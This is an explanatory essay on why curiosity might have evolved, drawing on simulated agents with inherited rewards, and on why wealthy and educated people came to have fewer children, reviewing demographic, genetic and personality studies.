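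Selection can overcome this because it acts over many lifetimes. Suppose an inherited variant makes unfamiliar places attractive, as if a first visit came with two extra meals. The forager then compares 3.4 + 2 = 5.4 with 5, and goes. Once the valley is familiar, the attraction wears off and hunger determines where the forager stays. Foragers with the variant eat better and leave more offspring, who inherit the attraction without needing to know the odds. Robson (2001), in *Why Would Nature Give Individuals Utility Functions?*, makes a related point about repeated gambles with unknown odds. Individuals with suitable inherited utilities can adapt quickly to whatever odds they meet, using a simple rule that involves no beliefs about probability.

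Samuelson and Swinkels put the general case in a short formula. An individual can accept or reject an option, such as a chance to eat. Let δ be the individual's estimate of how much accepting would raise the chance of reproductive success, and let *y* be an inherited liking for the act itself. The individual accepts if

*y* + δ > 0

If the individual processes information perfectly, the best value of *y* is zero, and a pure desire for descendants does better than any liking for food or sex. If the individual processes information imperfectly, some other value is almost always better. The liking should make up only for what the individual fails to grasp. In the valley example, a forager who looks one day ahead undervalues the trip and needs an extra incentive worth more than 1.6 meals, while one who could correctly calculate the next 30 days would need none.

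Samuelson and Swinkels wrote about food and temptation, not curiosity, but they also suggest that selection should make people especially afraid of dangers they can't safely learn about by trying. So we should expect curiosity mainly where finding out carries little risk. Orangutans fit this pattern. In *Contrasting responses to novelty by wild and captive orangutans* (2015), Sofia Forss and colleagues found that wild orangutans avoided unfamiliar objects, while zoo orangutans, for whom new objects are seldom dangerous, readily approached them.

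### Could curiosity be learned instead?

Animals might not need to inherit curiosity if they could learn it from experience. In the mid-twentieth century, the psychologist Clark Hull argued that animals have a few inborn drives, such as hunger and thirst, and come to like other things because they have led to food or relief. An animal that often found food by exploring would then learn to enjoy exploring.

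Singh, Lewis and colleagues review in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* why most psychologists rejected this explanation for curiosity. In some experiments, hungry rats explored unfamiliar spaces instead of eating, and rats crossed electrified grids to reach new places. Monkeys worked for hours on mechanical puzzles without any reward, and pressed a bar for a chance to look out of a window. A learned liking fades unless food keeps following it, but the appeal of exploring didn't fade. Children also start exploring so soon after birth that they have had little time to associate it with anything. The video-watching chimpanzees that Lewis and colleagues studied are a more recent example.

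These findings suggest that the drive is inborn, but they don't show that it raised fitness. Nobody can rerun human evolution without the drive, but researchers can run a similar experiment with simulated animals.

### Simulated animals with inherited rewards

Ackley and Littman (1992), in *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution*, let simulated agents evolve in a world with plants to eat and predators to avoid. Each agent inherited two small neural networks. The first evaluated the agent's situation and stayed fixed for life. The second chose actions, and learning adjusted it so that the agent repeated actions that had raised the first network's evaluation. Agents reproduced if they gathered enough energy, and otherwise they starved or predators ate them. Because nobody scored the agents, any useful sense of good and bad had to evolve.

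Populations that could both learn and evolve survived better than those that could do only one. Ackley and Littman then let one successful population run far beyond the original time limit, and it eventually died out. They attributed this partly to an effect they named shielding, in which one part of an agent's inheritance works so well that selection no longer corrects faults in another.

That experiment shows that selection alone can produce workable drives, but not that curiosity would be among them. In 2010, Singh and colleagues tested this more directly. They defined fitness as the amount of food an agent ate in its lifetime. They tried many reward functions, the rules that determine what an agent finds rewarding, and looked for the one that led agents to eat the most. Each agent started out knowing nothing about its surroundings and learned to get as much reward as it could.

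In the first experiment, the agent lived on a grid of 36 squares with walls between its four quarters. Two boxes stood in separate corners, and their locations changed from one life to the next but not during a life. A closed box always contained food. When the agent opened a box, it had one time step to eat before the food escaped. An open box had a 10% chance of closing at each step. The reward function could depend on whether the agent had just eaten and on whether each box was open, half-open or closed. Singh and colleagues tested 54,000 such functions.

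Some agents lived for 10,000 steps with food available throughout. The best reward function for them gave 0.7 or 0.3 for having eaten, depending on the state of the boxes. It also gave a hungry agent 0.1 or 0.2 for a half-open box, which the agent produced by opening a closed one. Agents with the best reward that depended only on food mostly waited beside one box until it closed. Those also rewarded for half-open boxes ran back and forth between the two boxes and ate more. Some other reward functions led to too much play, with agents keeping both boxes open even more of the time but not stopping to eat.

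Other agents lived for 20,000 steps, and the boxes were empty for the first 10,000. The best reward function still encouraged opening them, this time by giving a half-open box a smaller penalty than other hungry states (−0.01 instead of −0.05). By the time food appeared, the agents had learned where the boxes were and how to get between them.

Novelty mattered more in the second experiment. The agent lived among three short corridors, and a worm lay at the end of one of them. When the agent ate it, a new worm appeared at the end of one of the other two. The agent couldn't see a worm without standing on it, and it couldn't remember which corridors it had already checked. It lived for 10,000 steps, and its reward was

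*a* × (1 if it had just eaten, otherwise 0) + *b* × (1 − 1/*c*)

where *c* is the number of steps since the agent had last done the same thing in the same place. Repeating an action immediately earns nothing from the second term, while an action it hasn't tried for 100 steps earns 0.99 × *b*.

Agents rewarded only for food ate an average of 1.1 worms in their lifetimes. They got stuck because they expected worms in places where they had found them before. Agents that moved at random ate 60.5. The best reward function gave much more weight to novelty than to food (about 0.99 versus 0.15), and agents with those weights ate 408.7 worms.

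These worlds are very simple, and the researchers chose what the rewards could respond to, including novelty because they expected it to help. They also searched the possibilities systematically instead of letting a population evolve. The results therefore show that a liking for novelty can beat hunger alone by a wide margin, but not how often such a liking would evolve.

### Drives as a remedy for limited minds

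The novelty reward helped because the agents were limited in what they could do. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, varied those limits one at a time. They first let the agent see the worm but restricted how many steps ahead it could plan. An agent that couldn't plan at all gained nothing from a novelty reward, because it acted at random whatever it found rewarding. An agent that could plan eight steps ahead also gained nothing, because the worm was never farther away than that and the agent could already work out the shortest route to it. Between those extremes, the novelty reward helped a lot, in some cases as much as planning two steps further ahead.

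They then let agents plan without limit but handicapped them in other ways. In one world, the agent could not see the worm. In another, the agent could not tell apart the two squares of a dark room, so an agent that wanted only food kept entering and leaving on the same side, expecting to come out on the other. In a third, a large fan blew the agent back, which its model of the world could not represent.

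| World | Food reward only | Best inherited reward | Best agent for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden worm | 0.01 | 74.5 | 115.3 |
| Dark room | 13.8 | 89.5 | 90.3 |
| Fan | 33.5 | 80.6 | 82.6 |

The figures are worms eaten per 1,000 steps. In the world with the hidden worm, the comparison agent could remember where it had already looked, so its score shows how much better memory would have been than curiosity.

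In the experiment with the dark room and the fan, the best inherited reward strongly penalized going where the agent's predictions kept failing, and added only a small bonus for actions the agent had seldom tried. The agents learned to take the long way round. Whether selection should favour curiosity or caution therefore depends on which mistakes a mind tends to make. Humans may well need some of both, because people can solve some puzzles by paying more attention, while others only waste their time.

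A drive can also work in a world other than the one it was selected for. Sorg and colleagues gave the reward function that was best for the dark room to agents in the world with the fan. These agents ate 78.2 worms per 1,000 steps, almost as many as agents with the reward function chosen for that world.

### How a good design can come apart from fitness

Drives don't always work so well when conditions change. If the climate changes and only one valley in 50 is rich, a first visit brings an average of 2.14 meals, 2.86 fewer than staying at home, and the value of the information falls to 0.08 meals a day. A forager with 30 days left then loses an average of 0.46 meals by making the trip, but one who hasn't noticed the change will still feel the old attraction and go. The drive still works as it did when it evolved, when it was the best available design.

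Curiosity can also stop serving fitness when the learner improves. Sorg and colleagues conjecture that an agent without limits does not need extra rewards, because it can pursue the real goal directly. If one of the worm-eating agents gained perfect sight and memory but kept its old reward function, it would probably keep choosing novel moves over worms it could see, because novelty would still earn it more reward. People have improved in roughly this way. With writing, maps and statistics, they can often work out what information is worth, but they still enjoy finding out things that won't help them get food or have children.

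Whether curiosity looks useful also depends on when one judges it. Anyone who stopped the box experiment at step 10,000 would have seen agents that had spent their whole lives opening empty boxes, and might have concluded that their rewards were defective. In the second half, the same behaviour fed them. This resembles Wallace's "prepared in advance", but it required no foresight, because Singh and colleagues scored each reward function over whole lifetimes, including the second half. Human curiosity, by contrast, evolved before laboratories or universities existed, so its usefulness to foragers doesn't show whether it raises or lowers the number of children people have today.

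## Why the wealthy and educated had fewer children: explanations from 1930 to 2012

Births began to fall across most of Europe in the 1870s, at about the time the rich lost the reproductive advantage they had held in the period covered by the English wills. Demographers often date the start of a fertility decline to when fertility has dropped by 10%. By that measure, *Evolutionary Approach to Below Replacement Fertility* (Kaplan, Lancaster and colleagues, 2002) puts the start between 1880 and 1920 for most of Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand. France's decline had begun at the start of the nineteenth century. Most of Asia, Latin America and the Middle East saw marked declines between 1965 and 1985.

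*Maternal Risk of Breeding Failure Remained Low throughout the Demographic Transitions* describes a typical fall in fertility from more than five children per mother to fewer than three, which most European countries had completed by around 1970. The fall was not always steady. Fertility in the United States fell until the mid-1930s, rose to a peak in the late 1950s, and then dropped below replacement by the mid-1970s.

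Well-off and educated couples were usually the first to have fewer children. This is the opposite of what a biologist would expect, since animals tend to breed more when they have more food. There were exceptions. *Rethinking the Fertility Transition in Rural Aragón* found that in one rural area of Spain, short parents, who had probably grown up poorer, were more likely to stop having children early.

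### Fisher and the advantages of a small family

In 1930, R. A. Fisher, a founder of modern statistics and population genetics, argued that infertility makes people prosperous more than prosperity makes them infertile. He made this argument in *The Social Selection of Fertility*, a chapter of his book *The Genetical Theory of Natural Selection*, and wrote in the chapter's summary that infertility "gains social promotion".

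Suppose two equally able couples each have £1,200 for their children, and training for a profession costs £500. The couple with two children can give them £600 each, enough to train both, while the couple with six can give them only £200 each, so none can train. The profession therefore fills up with people from small families. If a tendency to have few children also runs in families, whether through physical fertility or temperament, these people will have few children themselves.

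Able people from large families sometimes rise too, but they then tend to marry people from families that rose partly because they were small. Their descendants inherit both the ability and the tendency to have few children. Francis Galton had noticed a special case in 1869. English peers liked to marry heiresses for their money, but a woman usually became an heiress because she had no brothers, often a sign that her parents were not very fertile. These couples tended to have few sons, and the peers' titles died out.

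Fisher was a eugenicist who believed that the upper classes had better hereditary abilities and that civilizations decayed when those classes failed to reproduce. He therefore campaigned for family allowances that would encourage them to have more children. The mechanism doesn't depend on these beliefs. Children from small families would still get ahead if ability were not inherited, because £600 buys more training than £200.

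Fisher's mechanism explains why small families and high status might go together, but not why births fell when they did. In 1600, dividing an inheritance among two children instead of six also gave each child more, yet the richest Englishmen left twice as many children as the poorest. Fertility in England more than halved between the 1870s and the 1930s, and genetic selection is much too slow to cause such a fall in only about two generations.

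### Vining's challenge

The question came up again in the 1980s as an objection to sociobiology, the study of social behaviour as a product of natural selection. Sociobiologists held that individuals use favourable circumstances to increase their share of the next generation's genes. Daniel Vining (1986), in *Social versus reproductive success*, countered that in modern cities, people with more wealth, success or measured aptitude have fewer children.

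Vining found the expected positive relationship only among people who had their children between 1935 and 1960, when fertility was rising. He pointed out that sociobiologists mostly cited those generations as support, although the generations before and after them showed the opposite. According to Liu and Lummaa (2013), his article drew evolutionary biologists' attention to the fall in fertility.

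One reply was that Vining had refuted a claim Darwinians didn't need to make. Natural selection produces desires that used to lead to children, and nothing guarantees that they still do. In *On the Use and Misuse of Darwinism in the Study of Human Behavior* (1992), the anthropologist Donald Symons wrote that if men wanted to maximize their fitness, they would compete fiercely to donate to sperm banks, and the banks would have to worry about male employees secretly adding their own sperm.

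Pérusse (1993), in *Cultural and reproductive success in industrial societies*, looked for those older desires in a representative sample of men in Quebec. He compared each man's social status with the number of children he had and with the number of conceptions his sex life might have produced without contraception. Status was unrelated to the number of actual children, but it accounted for as much as 62% of the variation in potential conceptions. Pérusse concluded that high-status men would still have more children if not for contraception and monogamy.

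His estimate assumes that people would have had the same sex lives without contraception, which is doubtful, since many women would presumably turn down a casual partner if every encounter risked a pregnancy. Men may also exaggerate, and high-status men may exaggerate more. Still, the two results differ so much that status probably did help men in Quebec find sexual partners, but sex no longer led reliably to children. This does not explain why married couples, who could have had as many children as they liked, wanted so few.

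### A strategy that pays later

One possible explanation is that small families increase fitness in the long run. Mace (2014), in *When not to have another baby*, notes that breeding as fast as possible does not leave the most descendants, as when a bird hatches too many chicks. Gillespie, Russell and Lummaa (2008), in *When fecundity does not equal fitness*, reported such a trade-off in eighteenth- and nineteenth-century Finland, using parish registers covering three generations.

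In a modern country nearly all children survive, so the benefit of having fewer would have to come later. Education and inherited wealth might help children marry well and raise more children of their own. In *More Status or More Children?* (1999), James Boone and Karen Kessler suggested that the benefit could take even longer to appear, because high-status families may leave fewer descendants in normal times but lose far fewer in a famine or other disaster.

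For example, a lineage in which everyone raises three children would have 81 descendants in the fourth generation, while a richer one in which everyone raises two would have 16. If a famine then killed 95% of the poor and 20% of the rich, about four of the 81 would survive, compared with about 13 of the 16.

This explanation predicts that people with small families will have more descendants than people with large ones, by the grandchildren's generation or a later one. If the benefit arrives in normal times, researchers should find that a moderate number of children, close to what people actually have, leads to the most descendants.

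### Old drives in new conditions

In *The Past Explains the Present* (1990), John Tooby and Leda Cosmides argued that people carry out adaptations that evolved under past conditions, and that whether these raise fitness today is partly luck. On this account, an explanation of small families need not show that they raise fitness in any generation.

Contraception is the most obvious new condition. For most of human history, people who wanted sex and cared for the babies that resulted did not need to want babies in advance to have them. In *The cultural evolution of fertility decline*, Colleran (2016) lists this explanation among the main evolutionary hypotheses as "adaptive lag".

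Modern contraceptives can't have started the decline. Births fell in France more than a century before the pill, and nineteenth-century couples relied heavily on withdrawal and abstinence. Those methods require restraint, so these couples must already have had a strong reason to want fewer children.

Kaplan and colleagues suggest that the wealthy and educated had fewer children because of two other old drives, one to gain wealth and status and one to invest in children's abilities. They argue that nearly all wealth among foragers is food, which people store in their bodies. A well-fed mother becomes fertile again sooner, so extra food leads to more children without anyone planning for them. A forager who tried to produce as much food as possible would therefore also leave nearly as many descendants as possible.

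Money does not raise fertility through any bodily process, and people can always find something else to spend it on. The same drives can therefore lead people to accumulate more wealth and have fewer children. This version of the explanation predicts that small families make descendants richer or better educated but not more numerous.

### Norms that spread by imitation

Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson put more weight on culture. In *Culture and the Evolutionary Process* (1985), they pointed out that people learn from teachers, employers and admired strangers as well as from their parents. To reach such positions, people often have to spend years on training they might otherwise have spent raising children. So the people others imitate are disproportionately those with small families.

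Suppose people who prefer small families raise an average of 0.75 children each, counting one parent per child as in the earlier model of farming, and all these children adopt their parent's preference. Each person with the preference also passes it to an average of 0.5 children from other families, perhaps as a teacher. The next generation then contains 25% more people with the preference, even though the number of copies of the original holders' genes has fallen by 25%.

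Imitation can be adaptive, as it is for cooks who prepare manioc, but nothing about it prevents people from copying habits that bring success at the expense of having children. Relatives might counter this by encouraging each other to have children, since they, unlike colleagues, have a genetic interest in those children. As people move to cities and spend less time with their relatives, they may hear less of this encouragement.

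If norms matter, small families should spread among people who communicate with each other, and not only where the economy has changed. Ron Lesthaeghe found evidence of this in *The Decline of Belgian Fertility* (1977). Along Belgium's language border, fertility fell earlier in French-speaking communities than in Flemish-speaking communities with similar economies. Wages and child deaths don't easily explain this difference.

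But culture and economics are hard to separate. A school changes what parents must pay for a child and also introduces the child to teachers who have small families. Colleran argues that models should let cultural and economic change influence each other, without assuming that either comes first. Burger, Lee and Sear (2024), in *Human Evolutionary Demography*, agree and add that schools and economic systems are products of cultural evolution.

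### Fathers in New Mexico

Counting grandchildren can at least separate the delayed-benefit explanation from the other two. Hillard Kaplan, Jane Lancaster and two colleagues did this in *Does Observed Fertility Maximize Fitness Among New Mexican Men?* (1995). Between July 1990 and July 1993, they interviewed 7,107 men in Albuquerque, including 3,762 Anglo and 2,789 Hispanic men. They interviewed 1,325 of the 7,107 at greater length.

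One study tested whether men with moderate numbers of children had the most grandchildren, and found no sign that they did. Men who had grown up in small families had more education and higher incomes, but they did not have more children than men from large families. So the fathers with the most children also tended to have the most grandchildren.

The sample was large, but the study could follow families only as far as grandchildren. That might be too early to see the benefit, particularly if wealth builds up over several generations. The researchers also relied on men's reports about their parents and children.

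### Four generations from Uppsala

Goodman, Koupil and Lawson (2012), in *Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness*, had much better records. They started with everyone born alive at Uppsala University Hospital in Sweden between 1915 and 1929, then excluded people they could not trace or who had emigrated permanently, which left 13,672. They used Swedish registers to follow these people and their descendants until the end of 2009.

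The parents of the hospital babies had an average of 3.2 children. The babies grew up to have 1.7 on average, and their children had 1.8. The babies' grandchildren had averaged 0.7 so far, but many were still young.

Small families helped children to get ahead. People from families with one or two children had school marks 0.33 standard deviations higher and incomes 0.21 standard deviations higher than people from families with seven or more. They were also much more likely to go to university. These comparisons adjust for the parents' social position, which mattered even more. Children of professionals or managers had incomes 0.77 standard deviations higher than children of unskilled workers.

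Children benefited most from having few siblings when their families already had high status. One reason Goodman and colleagues suggest is that a welfare state provides basic schooling to everyone, but families have to pay for private tuition and other extras themselves. This greater benefit helps explain why well-off parents might limit their families first.

None of these advantages led to more descendants. Children from large families were more likely to die young, but even counting those who died, they had about as many children on average as those from small families. In later generations, coming from a large family did not reduce the chances of surviving to 16 or marrying by 40. If anything, people from the largest families had slightly more grandchildren than people from the smallest. Since the number of children per person was about the same, parents who had eight children had roughly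 four times as many grandchildren as parents who had two.

Goodman and colleagues also estimated the long-term genetic contribution of each person in the 1915–1929 birth cohort. For every living descendant, they took the number of further children expected for someone of the same age and sex with the same number of children already. They multiplied this number by the descendant's relatedness to the cohort member, then added up the results. For example, a young grandchild who could expect 1.8 children would add 0.25 × 1.8 = 0.45.

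This total rose in nearly a straight line with the number of children a person had, without peaking or leveling off even among people with the largest families. A person's number of children accounted for 71% of the variation in the total, and number of grandchildren for 94%. So counting children is a reasonable way to measure fitness in a modern society, at least over this period.

By 2009, the great-grandchildren of low-status couples had more children than those of high-status couples, mainly because low-status families had started each generation earlier, so more of the latest one had already been born. Starting earlier helps a lineage outgrow others when the population is expanding, but it can make the lineage shrink sooner when each generation is smaller than the one before.

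The Uppsala results don't contradict Vining's inverse relationship, even though people with high-status parents had slightly more children than others. Most of the people born in 1915–1929 became parents between 1935 and 1960, the period Vining had identified as an exception. The difference was also largely among men, because many men from poor families had no children.

### Could small families still be adaptive?

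These studies make it very unlikely that small families increased the number of descendants within three or four generations in Sweden, or within two in New Mexico. We can't tell from them whether old drives or new norms were responsible, since both explanations predict higher status without more descendants.

A defender of the delayed benefit could reply that couples who can afford more children have more of them. Comparing large families with small ones would then hide the disadvantage of an extra child, much as rich people often have both expensive houses and expensive cars, even though money spent on one can't be spent on the other. Goodman and colleagues reduced this problem by looking separately at people of high and low status, and still found no peak. They couldn't remove it completely, because couples of the same status also differ in health, savings and help from relatives.

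Sweden also had no famine or invasion between 1915 and 2009, so these records can't test Boone and Kessler's idea about disasters. But for their idea to work, the descendants would have to keep their high status until a disaster came. Family size accounted for 2.0% of the variation in education among the original couples' children, 1.1% among their grandchildren and 0.3% among their great-grandchildren. An advantage that fades so fast probably can't make up for starting with a quarter as many grandchildren.

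Some researchers still think that their colleagues abandoned adaptive explanations too quickly. Fieder (2022) calls it an unsupported assumption that behaviour in industrial societies is partly maladaptive. He cites recent studies in which men with higher incomes had more children, and one that found the same among younger generations of women. Cully and Shenk (2024), in *Ecological Evolutionary Demography*, also say that research on individual adaptation has helped to solve apparent paradoxes, including the fall in fertility.

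The findings on income weaken Vining's claim that success now generally reduces reproduction. However, they concern share of the gene pool, whereas the Uppsala result concerns how far people fall short of the number of children they could raise. Rich men can have more children than poor men while both fall far short of that number.

In *The offspring quantity–quality trade-off and human fertility variation*, Lawson and Borgerhoff Mulder (2016) explain why modern parents might nevertheless respond sensibly to their circumstances. Children no longer earn their keep, and fewer relatives live nearby to help with them. Because most children survive, money parents spend on them is less likely to be wasted. Siblings therefore compete more for their parents' resources than they did on a farm. This explains why parents who want successful children limit their families, but it doesn't show that successful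 children have more children themselves.

A related possibility is that people evolved to make sure of having some descendants. *Maternal Risk of Breeding Failure* found that in Finland the risk of leaving none stayed low even as families shrank. Lower child mortality would have this effect. If half of all children die, a couple with five has about a 3% chance of losing them all. If only 1% die, a couple with two has a 0.01% chance. Parents with two children today may feel safer than parents with five once did. But natural selection would still favour those who had a third, as long as they could raise it.

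### How much of the decline was due to curiosity?

Part of the fall in births caused no loss of descendants. When 40% of children survive, parents need five births to raise two, but when 95% survive they need only about 2.1. A couple who raised two children in 1930 passed on as many copies of their genes as a typical couple in pre-industrial England who had five children and buried three. But they had fewer descendants than they could have had, since with 1930s medicine they could probably have raised all five.

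Lower mortality also made each birth a larger commitment, because more babies lived long enough to need food and schooling. But it did not always start the decline in births, which in some parts of Europe began before infant deaths fell.

Schooling became more expensive and more financially rewarding. American men with graduate degrees earned about 2.3 times as much as men with only elementary schooling in 1958, and more than 3.5 times as much by 1990, according to Kaplan and Lancaster's *An Evolutionary and Ecological Analysis* (2003). Parents who can spend 200 units on their children can raise five at 40 units each, or two at 100. When only the second option produces graduates, many parents choose it.

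The New Mexico researchers suggest that an otherwise sensible way of making decisions fails when parents face this choice. A forager's child can only eat so much, and extra help eventually makes little difference, so it makes sense to invest in one child until the benefits tail off and then have another. In a modern economy, spending more on education keeps bringing benefits for much longer, so parents who follow the old rule may never reach the point where another child seems the better investment.

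Kaplan and colleagues use this to explain why the wealthy were the first to have fewer children. Their children were more likely to survive, and educated parents could teach them better, so each year of schooling brought a greater return. Public schools, clean water and vaccines later gave poorer families similar incentives.

They think the further drop below replacement had more to do with people delaying parenthood. Women's wages rose, household appliances reduced the value of staying at home, and both sexes spent longer in education. People also took longer to choose a partner, partly because divorce had become more common. Many still wanted two children but started too late to have them.

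Before effective contraception, accidental births could make up for people having fewer children than they wanted. In a population where everyone wants two children, if 20% have three by accident and 10% have only one, the average is 2.1. If contraception reduces the accidents to 5% and having children later leaves 25% with only one, the average falls to 1.8, even though everyone still wants two.

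Curiosity could have contributed directly if people put off having children because they enjoyed learning. Some surely did, but none of these studies measured this, and higher wages give most students a more ordinary reason to stay in school. Births fell as schooling began to raise wages, which suggests that people studied for the money, but this timing is weak evidence because few people before then could study for long, even if they wanted to.

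Curiosity probably contributed much more to the shortfall in children indirectly than directly. It helped people discover how infections spread, build industries that needed skilled workers, and eventually develop the pill. These developments changed the conditions in which the desires for sex, status and successful children had evolved. To the extent that any inherited drive explains the shortfall, those desires seem to explain most of it.

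Kaplan and Lancaster point out that modern workers, like foragers but unlike farmers, prosper by spending years acquiring skills and can move to wherever those skills are useful. A forager who learned to hunt brought home meat that helped his wife conceive again, whereas a couple living on an engineer's salary must decide whether they want another child.

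## What births and genes have shown since 2016

The Uppsala records show who left descendants, but not which gene variants became more common as a result. Since 2016, researchers have studied this more directly by using people's DNA to estimate how long they were likely to stay in school, then comparing that estimate with how many children they had.

The estimate is a polygenic score, a sum over many gene variants that statistically predicts a trait. To build one for schooling, geneticists search the DNA of hundreds of thousands of people for variants that are slightly more common among those who studied longer. They weight each variant by how strongly it is linked to schooling and add up the weights of the variants each person carries. They rescale the scores so the average is 0 and the standard deviation, a measure of how widely people differ, is 1.

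To measure selection, researchers divide each person's number of children by the average for people born in the same year. Hugh-Jones and Edwards (2024), in *Natural Selection Across Three Generations of Americans*, explain the rule that connects this ratio to evolution:

change in average score per generation = covariance of score and relative number of children

Suppose half of a population has a score of +1 and averages 1.9 children, while the other half has a score of −1 and averages 2.1. The relative numbers are 0.95 and 1.05, so the covariance is

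(1 × 0.95 − 1 × 1.05) / 2 = −0.05

Counting the children gives the same answer. Of every 200 children, 95 have parents from the high-scoring half and 105 have parents from the other half. If children match their parents on average, their mean score is (95 − 105) / 200 = −0.05.

This method measures share of the gene pool. It also accounts for help between relatives, because any extra children a woman helps her sister raise count towards the total for the sister, who carries many of the same variants.

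### Schooling scores in three countries

Beauchamp (2016), in *Genetic evidence for natural selection in humans in the contemporary United States*, tested seven polygenic scores in Americans of European ancestry born between 1931 and 1953. Women and men with higher scores for schooling had fewer children. He estimated that selection was reducing schooling by about a month and a half per generation, which is tiny compared with the actual increase in schooling.

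Kong, Frigge and colleagues (2017), in *Selection against variants in the genome associated with educational attainment*, had a much larger sample, 109,120 Icelanders born between 1910 and 1975. A score one standard deviation higher went with 0.084 fewer children for women and 0.054 fewer for men. The women averaged 2.84 children and the men 2.73. Each parent passes on half of a child's genes, so the change per generation is

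women: (−0.084 / 2) / 2.84 = −0.015

men: (−0.054 / 2) / 2.73 = −0.010

Together, these lower the average score by 0.025 standard deviations per generation. About 51% of the new generation would then score below the old average, instead of 50%.

People with higher scores also have children later, so their generations are longer. Allowing for this, Kong and colleagues calculated that the average score was falling by 0.010 standard deviations per decade. They then checked the scores of Icelanders born since 1940 and found that the average had fallen by 0.012 per decade of birth, which agrees with the calculation within the margin of error. They left out older people because people with high scores tend to live longer, so those who had survived to give DNA were not typical of their generation.

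The score accounts for only 3.74% of the variation in schooling, so it probably misses much of the decline. Kong and colleagues assumed that all genetic influences account for 30% and that the unmeasured ones affect fertility in the same way. The decline would then be √(30 / 3.74), or about 2.8, times as fast as measured. They estimated that this would lower IQ by 0.3 points per decade. Over the middle of the twentieth century, however, measured IQ in other countries rose by about 3 points per decade.

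Nearly all of the difference in family size came from early births. When Kong and colleagues excluded the 18% of children born to mothers aged 21 or younger, women's scores no longer predicted how many children they had. Women with high scores had fewer children between the ages of 22 and 30, but enough more after 30 to make up the difference. So selection in Iceland worked mainly against the variants carried by people who did not become parents very young, and it may weaken as very early births become rarer.

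Time spent in education doesn't explain most of this. Among women who had only the compulsory ten years of schooling, a one-unit higher score was still associated with 0.079 fewer children, almost the same as among all women. Kong and colleagues suggest that the score also reflects a tendency to plan ahead and delay gratification.

Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui (2022), in *Human Capital Mediates Natural Selection in Contemporary Humans*, studied the UK Biobank, a collection of health and genetic data from British volunteers. They had genetic scores for 409,629 people of European descent and used the 348,595 who were old enough to have probably finished having children. The volunteers were not typical of the British population, and correcting for this made the estimated effects 48% larger on average.

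After the correction, 23 of the 33 scores tested had a statistically significant relationship with family size. The score for schooling was falling by 0.030 standard deviations per generation, close to the figure for Iceland, and the score for cognitive ability by 0.014. The score for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) was rising by 0.026.

These effects were much stronger among people who had low incomes, had little schooling or lived without a partner. Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui explain this with an economic theory of fertility, in which a higher wage makes children more affordable but also makes time off work more expensive. They argue that the lost earnings matter more to people with little money, while among richer people the two influences roughly cancel out.

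That explanation fit the American data less well. Hugh-Jones and Edwards studied 8,827 white Americans in the survey that Beauchamp had used. They found stronger selection among poorer and unmarried people, but not among the less educated. Scores associated with more schooling still tended to go with fewer children in each of three generations, which they reconstructed from the participants' numbers of siblings, children and grandchildren.

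They also tried to correct for the inaccuracy of the scores. For cognitive performance, they estimated a genetic decline of 0.055 standard deviations per generation, or about 0.6 IQ points. They call such figures best guesses, because the confidence intervals are wide and don't include every source of error.

### What the schooling scores can't show

Polygenic scores partly reflect the family in which someone grew up. Parents with high scores tend to have more education and money, and their children inherit both the genetic variants and those advantages. Comparing siblings avoids much of this problem, because siblings share a home while chance determines which of their parents' variants each receives.

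Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui made this comparison with 31,169 people from 17,161 groups of siblings. The effects on family size were about 70% smaller than in the full sample, and none was statistically significant on its own. The variants may therefore reduce fertility much less than the full-sample figures suggest. They could still be becoming rarer as fast as those figures suggest, because even a variant with no effect on fertility becomes rarer if it is more common in families that have few children.

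The link to curiosity is weaker still. *Curiosity across the adult lifespan* found that education explained only about half a percent of the variation in curiosity. The Icelandic score explained less than 4% of the variation in schooling. If the score were related to curiosity only through schooling, the correlation between them would be about √0.0374 × √0.005, or 0.014. The true correlation could be larger if some variants affect both schooling and curiosity, but nobody can infer it from school records.

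The scores also can't be used to rank populations. Many of the variants in a score are only markers that tend to be inherited with others that matter, and this pattern differs between people of different ancestry. A score built from data on Europeans can therefore be biased for people of other ancestries, even apart from differences in schools and living conditions. *The Bell Curve Revisited* leaves racial inequality out of its analysis because its scores do not allow unbiased comparisons between people of different continental ancestries.

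### Do curious people have fewer children?

A more direct approach is to compare people's personalities with how many children they have. No large study seems to have done this with a strict measure of curiosity, but several have used openness to experience. Open people tend to be curious, imaginative and interested in unfamiliar ideas.

In *Birth-Cohort Effects in the Association Between Personality and Fertility*, Jokela (2012) combined two surveys covering 10,253 Americans born between 1914 and 1974. He estimated how each personality trait affected the odds of having a first child in a given year, then a second, and so on. Women one standard deviation higher in openness had 9% lower odds of having their next child, and men had 7% lower odds.

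The relationship strengthened over time. Among people born in the 1920s, one standard deviation of openness reduced the odds by 6% for women and 3% for men, though the figure for men could easily be due to chance. Among those born in the 1960s, the reduction was 18% for both sexes. At that rate, a person one standard deviation above average would have odds about a third lower than a person one standard deviation below average.

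When Jokela adjusted for education and parents' social position, this trend shrank by only 9% among women and 19% among men. He suggests that open people are more willing to live unconventionally, and that having few or no children became a realistic option only recently.

However, the people born in the 1960s were only in their mid-twenties to mid-thirties when they were surveyed. Some of the more open people among them probably had children later, so the result for this group may partly reflect delayed parenthood. Delay is unlikely to explain all of it, because a similar trend appeared in the Wisconsin survey, which had almost no participants that young.

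Another difficulty is that the surveys measured personality after most participants had had their children. Parenthood can change people, and parents of four may call themselves less adventurous because raising children has left them little free time. Openness is also broader than curiosity. It includes artistic interests and goes with unconventional values, which could reduce fertility even if curiosity did not.

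Studies elsewhere give mixed results. Skirbekk and Blekesaune (2014) studied 7,017 Norwegians born between 1927 and 1968 and reported in *Personality traits increasingly important for male fertility* that openness reduced men's fertility, but did not report this for women. In *Big Five personality traits and trajectories of fertility expectations* (2025), men who consistently expected to become fathers were more open than men in some of the other groups. An online survey described in PsyPost's *People with high openness to experience tend to have fewer children* is consistent with Jokela's finding, but its 1,024 participants were only 32 on average and were recruited through their friends.

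Polygenic scores for openness had no statistically significant relationship with family size in the British study or in Hugh-Jones and Edwards's American study. This is weak evidence, because these scores predict personality poorly.

We can still make a rough estimate of what Jokela's results would mean for the gene pool. Over all his participants, one standard deviation of openness went with about 8% fewer births. As mentioned earlier, common genetic variants account for about 21% of the variation in openness. If the genetic part of openness affects fertility as much as the rest does, the average would change by

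0.21 × −0.08 = −0.017

standard deviations per generation. With the 18% figure for the youngest group, it would be about −0.04. Either is small, and both could be too high if the link between openness and family size comes mostly from upbringing.

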